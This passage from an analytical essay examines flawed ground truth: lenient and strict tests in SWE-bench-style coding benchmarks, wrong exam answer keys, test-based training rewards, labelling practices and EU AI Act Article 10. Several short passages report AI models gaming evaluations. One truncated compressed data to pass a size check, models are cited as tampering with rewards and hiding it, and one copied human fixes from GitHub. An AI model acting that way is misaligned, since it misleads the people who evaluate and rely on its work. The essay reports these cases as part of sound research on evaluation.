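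Errors from overly strict and overly lenient tests can cancel out in a benchmark score. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 80 of 100 tasks and wrong patches for the other 20. If the tests reject 10% of the correct patches and accept 40% of the wrong ones, they misjudge eight patches in each group, and the agent still scores 80%.

| | Tests pass it | Tests fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct patches | 72 | 8 |
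| 20 wrong patches | 8 | 12 |

The agent's score of 80% is correct, even though 16 of the 100 grades are wrong. An audit that repairs only the strict tests would raise the score to 88%, and one that repairs only the lenient tests would lower it to 72%. Either audit would make the repaired tests fairer but the total score less accurate. Any "corrected" score therefore calls for caution if the audit looked for only one kind of fault.

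A patch that fixes the fault may still not be good enough to use. METR had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for bugs and others for poor style. The agents scored about 24 points lower on average when judged by the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted. METR adds that the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after feedback. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy label for a repair that a project would accept, and in this study it overstated how many patches the maintainers would accept.

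### Wrong answers in exam keys

Many other benchmarks for language models are exams with one official answer per question. If the official answer is wrong, the benchmark both rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one.

MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, covers 57 subjects from law to virology. Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contains errors, including unclear questions and wrong answers. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, and specialists wrote its questions to be too difficult for the models of the time. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers later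 estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health.

Difficulty probably contributes to these errors, because fewer people can tell when the official answer to a hard question is wrong. A coding task at least comes with a human-written fix that runs, whereas an exam's answer key may rest on one specialist's judgment.

### When the tests become the reward

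Developers also use such tests in training, in place of a reward model. The model's code earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In *ProgramBench Vetted*, the company Vetto recommends its own programming tasks for training because their many tests can also reward partial progress.

A fault in a benchmark gives a wrong impression of what a model can do, but the same fault in a training reward changes what the model learns. Suppose a model attempts the pylint task four times and repairs the diagrams each time, but only one attempt uses the name `get_annotation`. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the software rescales them around their average, as it does with a judge model's scores, they become about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Training then discourages three valid repairs and encourages the model to guess the names the original developer chose.

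Suppose instead that the tests are lenient, and the model makes three attempts at the Django password task: a complete repair, one that omits the conversion to text, and one that doesn't work at all. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which become +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. The incomplete repair is reinforced as much as the complete one, so the model gets no signal from the reward that the conversion matters.

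A model may also learn to satisfy the test instead of the request. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE data-compression task whose hidden test checked only that the compressed version was smaller. One model passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which left it unreadable. This happened during an evaluation, but if the same test had been used as a training reward, it would have reinforced the trick. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models tampered with their rewards during training and concealed it. The audits of SWE-bench don't cover the tests that AI companies use in training, so they can't show how often any of this happens in commercial models.

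### Inspecting and repairing the tests

Executable tests have an advantage over most labels in other fields because other people can inspect, rerun and repair them. Anyone who doubts the pylint example can run the tests and see the error. Yu and colleagues regraded 11,041 old patches without rerunning any agents, whereas correcting ImageNet required people to look at tens of thousands of pictures.

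Repairs to a benchmark help people interpret its scores only if they know about the repairs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs *SWE-bench Verified* independently, labels it "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark, explains why 16 of the 500 tasks are left out and lists each change to the set-up. OpenAI disclosed less. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that the company published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the verdicts one by one.

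Rerunning a test shows whether a patch passes, but deciding whether the test is fair takes judgement, and reviewers do not always agree. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' verdicts on the type of fault overlapped with the AI agents' in only 74% of cases.

The most thorough repair so far comes from a team that includes Scale AI, the maker of SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. When a hidden test checked something missing from the instructions, the team added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human repair, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed.

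One task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Agents reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". Every attempt failed until the instructions mentioned removing the ".app" ending, after which all five of the systems tested solved the task. Instructions were repaired for 27 tasks, including 18 that no system had solved before. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, which is strong evidence that the tasks, not the models, caused most of these failures.

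The team also cut off agents' internet access after finding that one leading model had solved 351 of the tasks by copying the human-written fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The best system on the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the tasks. That score could still be too high. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training. Their engineers also wrote almost no new tests. They discarded 33 tasks because the tests checked too little, and strengthened the tests for one more. OpenAI's engineers had named weak tests as the main fault in about twice as many tasks. Running TestJack on the patches that passed the repaired benchmark would show how many do what the instructions ask.

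## Who may set the standard, and how it can be challenged

The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro decided what counted as a fair instruction, and anyone who disagrees can rerun the tests. Few people outside the industry need to care who gave the engineers that authority. A patient whom a risk score does not flag has more reason to ask who set its standard. The patient never agreed to that standard, and the program's high accuracy should not reassure them, because its developer calculated that accuracy from the disputed labels.

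A ground truth is legitimate if its makers had the right to set it and must answer for it to the people it affects. Researchers have looked for legitimacy in a record of the makers' doubts, control over the instructions, an honest statement of limits, and a say for the people affected. European law will soon add other duties.

### A record of doubts

In the 2021 paper where he calls a bias-free algorithm an oxymoron, Jaton also asks what makes one way of building a ground truth more moral than another. He thinks universal values such as fairness matter but give developers no procedure to follow. He turns instead to the philosopher William James's idea of "genuine options", which Jaton describes as pressing choices that lead to different possible futures. For Jaton, morality consists of stopping at such a choice and investigating it together.

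Jaton finds these choices in three areas: defining the problem, assembling the data and labelling them. Members of the saliency laboratory he observed decided that faces should matter, discussed leaving out basketball photographs, and paid for labels drawn as rectangles instead of outlines. Under Jaton's proposal, each choice that a team investigates and writes up earns one point. The totals for the three areas are plotted on three axes and joined to make a triangle, with a larger triangle indicating more morality. Jaton suggests that projects would need "moral secretaries" to keep the records on which the scores are based.

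The triangle's area is not proportional to the number of doubts a team records. If one team records two doubts in each of the three categories and another records four in each, the second team's triangle is four times as large, though it recorded only twice as many doubts. A third team that records six doubts about labels and none about anything else gets a flat line with no area, although it recorded as many doubts as the first.

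A bigger problem is that a team can inflate any such count by splitting one doubt into five or writing up doubts it never had. Jaton concedes that the scheme may seem "fussy, even bureaucratic", but he values its potential to bind companies, which lists of principles rarely do. The count also adds little if, as he notes, readers would have to consult the records to judge how serious the doubts were.

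A careful team may also choose badly. The developer of the hospital risk score could have debated for a month whether cost was a fair measure of need, recorded every argument and kept cost. A team that picked a better label without hesitating would have scored zero. The developer's records would still have been useful, because a hospital that read the reasons for choosing cost could have objected before it bought the program. That benefit comes from letting outsiders see the decision, however long the team deliberated.

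### Who gives the instructions

Annotators often have little choice in how they label data. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) criticise research on faulty labels for focusing on annotators' personal views and neglecting the people who instruct them. They spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label data for clients. They also interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers at larger labelling firms and engineers who use labelled images.

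| | Company in Buenos Aires | Company in Sofia |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 200 employees, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods | About 60 freelancers, refugees and migrants from the Middle East |
| Pay | $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum | Per picture, sometimes per label |
| Common complaints | Low pay, fixed shifts, no working from home | Too little steady work |

In one project, a client sent the Sofia company photographs for a face-recognition product. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no category for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Even so, they called the work easy, and the annotator managing the project recalled no questions about it. The company's founder did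 not know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew about the project. She said the team would ask the client if it was unsure of a label, because "we usually obey everything that they say".

The Buenos Aires team once had more freedom. A potential client wanted it to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and to devise the categories itself. The annotators began with five categories, added others, and wondered whether an SUV was a car. A quality analyst said they were trying to guess what the client would value most. Giving each annotator a single category saved time but left too few people to check the counts. The analyst said the client would not pay for cross-checking.

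At both companies, annotators passed their doubts up to a superior more often than they discussed them with each other, and the client had the final say. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, most people gave some version of "what the client expects". Researchers often treat agreement among annotators as evidence that a label is right, but in such a company it may only show that everybody followed the same instruction.

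In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) argue that talk of "bias" hides these relationships. Their opening example is Facebook's "real name" policy, under which an algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America and the company cancelled their accounts. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data might have fixed the errors, but it would not have settled who decides what a real name is or whether Facebook needed the policy at all.

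They also describe why annotators rarely object. Workers on labelling platforms can lose their accounts for not following instructions, so people who depend on the income have good reason to keep quiet. One worker, a retired woman in Venezuela, had a monthly pension worth about one US dollar.

But labels aren't wrong just because a client controls them. Annotators at both companies found clear instructions helpful, and the experiment with dress codes and forum rules showed that people label violations better when they know the rule. A company owned by well-paid annotators could also adopt the list of seven ethnicities. Miceli and colleagues themselves say that standard instructions are not harmful in principle. Their analysis identifies whom to hold responsible for an instruction, but showing that the instruction is bad requires a separate argument.

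Their interpretation is also hard to test. When annotators called the labels obvious, the researchers concluded that the annotators had come to see the client's categories as natural. This conclusion is convincing for the list of ethnicities, which left out the annotators' own region. But some labels are obvious, such as "door" or "tyre" on a damaged car, and annotators who agree with an instruction may simply think it is right.

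### Reliability in a stated context

Högberg and colleagues are more concerned with how far anyone should rely on a ground truth than with who sets it. They want developers to claim only "situated reliability", meaning that a model is reliable in a particular setting rather than in general.

Two old datasets show how a choice can persist after the reasons for it no longer apply. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28, about 5% of the original pixels, because computers were less powerful then. Researchers have since trained thousands of programs that accept only the smaller format. The other dataset labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its maker labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", which is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat. But the dataset doesn't record which species these were,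 so researchers can't tell whether a program that classifies one of them as edible is wrong.

In the Mars maps described earlier, merging 14 types of terrain into 5 raised accuracy from 74% to 92%. Part of that gain is automatic, because confusing two kinds of sand no longer counts as an error once both have the same name. To put the accuracy claim in context, a developer should report both figures and explain which decisions each map can support.

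Högberg and colleagues disagree with critics who expect more data to solve the problem. More data may improve a model, they argue, but people will still have chosen what to collect and how to label it. Other critics complain that documenting these choices takes too much work. Högberg and colleagues accept that it takes work but consider it necessary. They don't address how the work and its benefits are divided, since the makers of a dataset do the documenting and most of the benefit goes to others who use the dataset later.

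A more serious weakness is that a developer can state a context so narrowly that the claim can't fail. "Reliable on images like ours" is safe, but a hospital can't judge from it whether its scanners and patients are similar enough. A statement of limits also doesn't bind later users. Högberg and colleagues mention the UCI Adult dataset, which was collected to demonstrate a visualisation tool but has since been used for many other purposes. Högberg and colleagues also recommend building several ground truths for one task, which is more useful than stating limits because developers can then measure how much a result changes when the choices behind the ground truth change.

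### A measured length and an opinion

The title of their paper calls *every* ground truth a human construction. A critic could object that this puts a measured length and an opinion in the same category. To a similar objection, that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, Högberg and colleagues reply that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critic. A surveyor who works in feet instead of metres writes down 9.84 instead of 3, but a fixed formula converts one into the other, while none exists for converting the views of people who find a comment harmless into those of people who find it offensive.

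In another of their examples from Mars, researchers cataloguing new craters called a crater "fresh" if they had one image of the place without it and a later image with it. They chose that definition, and it probably excludes some recent craters that lack an earlier image. But people who accept it and disagree about a crater can look at the two images to find out who is wrong, whereas people who accept the same definition of "offensive" may still disagree after checking everything there is to check.

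People choose what to record whether they are measuring a crater or collecting opinions, but opinions leave much more to judgement. The word "constructed" fairly describes the choice of definition, but it is misleading if it suggests that every answer is equally open to dispute. The statement by Miceli and colleagues that "data never represents an absolute truth" does suggest this. A competent surveyor with an accurate instrument has enough authority to settle the width of a crater, but when the answer is an opinion, somebody also has to justify whose opinion counts.

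### A say for the people affected

One way to justify the standard is to involve the people who will live with the result. Miceli (2022), in *Whose Truth?*, worked with annotators at the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia on forms of documentation that would let them question instructions and help shape them. This could improve the labels, because annotators see pictures that the client may never look at, but it would not give the people in the photographs a say.

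A public exercise in 2023 changed a chatbot's rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults which principles an AI system should follow. Participants proposed statements online and voted on each other's, casting an average of 34 votes each. The organisers kept statements with broad support across groups of voters, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with a list Anthropic had already written.

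Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The first model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the second at language and mathematics. In 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

The organisers matched their sample to American adults by age, gender, income and region, so it represented that country's adults reasonably well, but not users elsewhere. Selecting for broad support also removed the principles that divided people, much as the saliency researchers removed pictures without an agreed object, and the majority may reject a minority's most important demand. Anthropic also decided which results to adopt. The participants still had more influence than the visitors to Delphi's website, whose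 questions entered its training data with answers written by paid workers. They also took part themselves, unlike the simulated jurors in jury learning.

Participation isn't suitable for every label. Patients shouldn't vote on whether a tumour is malignant, but neither medical knowledge nor a larger dataset can settle whether a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, or whether extra care should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. Patients can reasonably have a say in those questions.

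### What European law requires of labels

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. These duties don't normally apply to comment filters, general chatbots or research benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text of the article on data, as amended in July 2026. Four of its requirements affect labels:

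- The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must manage labelling and other data preparation in a way that suits the system's purpose.
- It must set out its assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".
- It must look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them.
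- Its data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also be complete and "free of errors", though only "to the best extent possible".

The requirement on assumptions is the most helpful one for proxy labels. If every bill behind the hospital risk score were accurate, an inspector who looked only for errors would find none. If the same rule had applied to the score's developer, the company would have had to write down that it was using cost as a measure of need, and an inspector could have asked for evidence. But the article doesn't require assumptions to be correct. To reject the label, the inspector would probably have to argue that the data were irrelevant or led to discrimination.

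Labels count as data that should be free of errors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which applies the standard to datasets "including the labels". Readers sometimes omit the qualification that data should be error-free to the best extent possible, which leaves a standard that hardly any large dataset could meet. The European Commission omits it in its own non-binding summary of the article. So does a table in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners' difficulties with data-quality rules, which gives one duty as "Datasets shall be error-free".

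### What counts as an error

Article 10 doesn't define an error. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on 1,000 past applications that its recruiters marked "suitable" or "unsuitable". An auditor could count the errors in several ways.

| What counts as an error | Labels in error |
|---|---|
| The label breaks the company's written criteria | 30 |
| Most of a panel of other recruiters would have given the opposite label | 120 |
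| The label is wrong about how well the person would have done the job | Unknown, because the company rejected most applicants |

The same labels are therefore 3% wrong, 12% wrong or impossible to check, depending on which definition is used. The wording about the intended purpose supports the last definition, since the company wants people who will do the job well, but nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed. The written criteria are much easier to apply, but they may be unfair. If they penalise anyone who took a career break to raise children, a label can follow them perfectly and still discriminate.

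The most workable approach is probably to count errors against the written criteria, report separately how often other recruiters disagree, and challenge the criteria themselves under the requirements on assumptions and bias. The article allows this approach but does not require it.

*PETLP* (2025), a paper on using social media data in research, interprets the duty in terms of risk and the dataset as a whole. Differential privacy, for example, protects individuals by adding a measured amount of random noise to data, which deliberately makes some of it less accurate. *PETLP* argues that a provider may still use this technique if the dataset remains fit for its purpose and the provider documents and tests the trade-off.

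This makes sense for random noise, which largely cancels out in training, but it is riskier when the errors fall on one group. If 20 of the 1,000 applications have wrong labels, the overall error rate is only 2%, but if all 20 belong to the 50 applicants with foreign qualifications, 40% of that group's labels are wrong. Article 10 gives an inspector some basis for objecting, because it also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

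### Dates, standards and access

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

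The law presumes that a provider who follows one of these "harmonised" standards meets the corresponding requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

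One of the unfinished standards covers datasets. It will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a June 2025 draft with separate sections for raw data and annotations, including how to reduce annotation bias. Davenport, who leads the working group, asked for more contributors and told volunteers to seek nomination through their national standards body.

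The committee's definition of "correct" could determine much of what counts as an "error" in practice, so the committee's legitimacy matters too. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how EU standards for AI are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

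Enforcement will also depend on who can see the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that providers must document how they collected and processed their data and give information about their datasets to the organisations that use their systems, but concludes that a full check of data quality often needs more access than current rules provide. A rejected job applicant has even less access. The Act lets people complain to a national authority and, in some cases, ask what part a system played in a decision about them, but neither right includes seeing the labels.

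### Datasheets and whether people use them

Before the Act existed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a voluntary form of documentation called a datasheet. A dataset's makers fill it in for future users by answering questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid.

Miceli and colleagues think the datasheet questions leave out too much. One question is whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by race or age. The Sofia company's client could have answered it by listing its seven ethnicities, without explaining how an annotator was meant to recognise them. Datasheets also separate the creators of a dataset from its users, although a client who orders labels is both. Miceli and colleagues would add questions about who devised the categories, who settled disagreements and whose product the labels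 serve. Högberg and colleagues want makers to explain how other choices could have changed the result and what conditions a new setting must meet.

Popular datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, are much better documented than unpopular ones, but a completed description isn't always informative. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section that the site's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. Högberg and colleagues criticise the site's ImageNet page for not explaining enough about the pictures' sources, the categories and the labellers for readers to judge whether the dataset suits their needs.

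Figures from a public website also leave out the datasets that companies keep private. Miceli and colleagues report that clients often regard the information needed for documentation as a trade secret and see documentation as slow, expensive and optional. Annotators may know about problems that should be documented, but they risk their income by raising them. In another project at the Sofia company, annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars without knowing what the labels were for. The client asked the researchers not to publish details of the labels because it considered them a strategic advantage.
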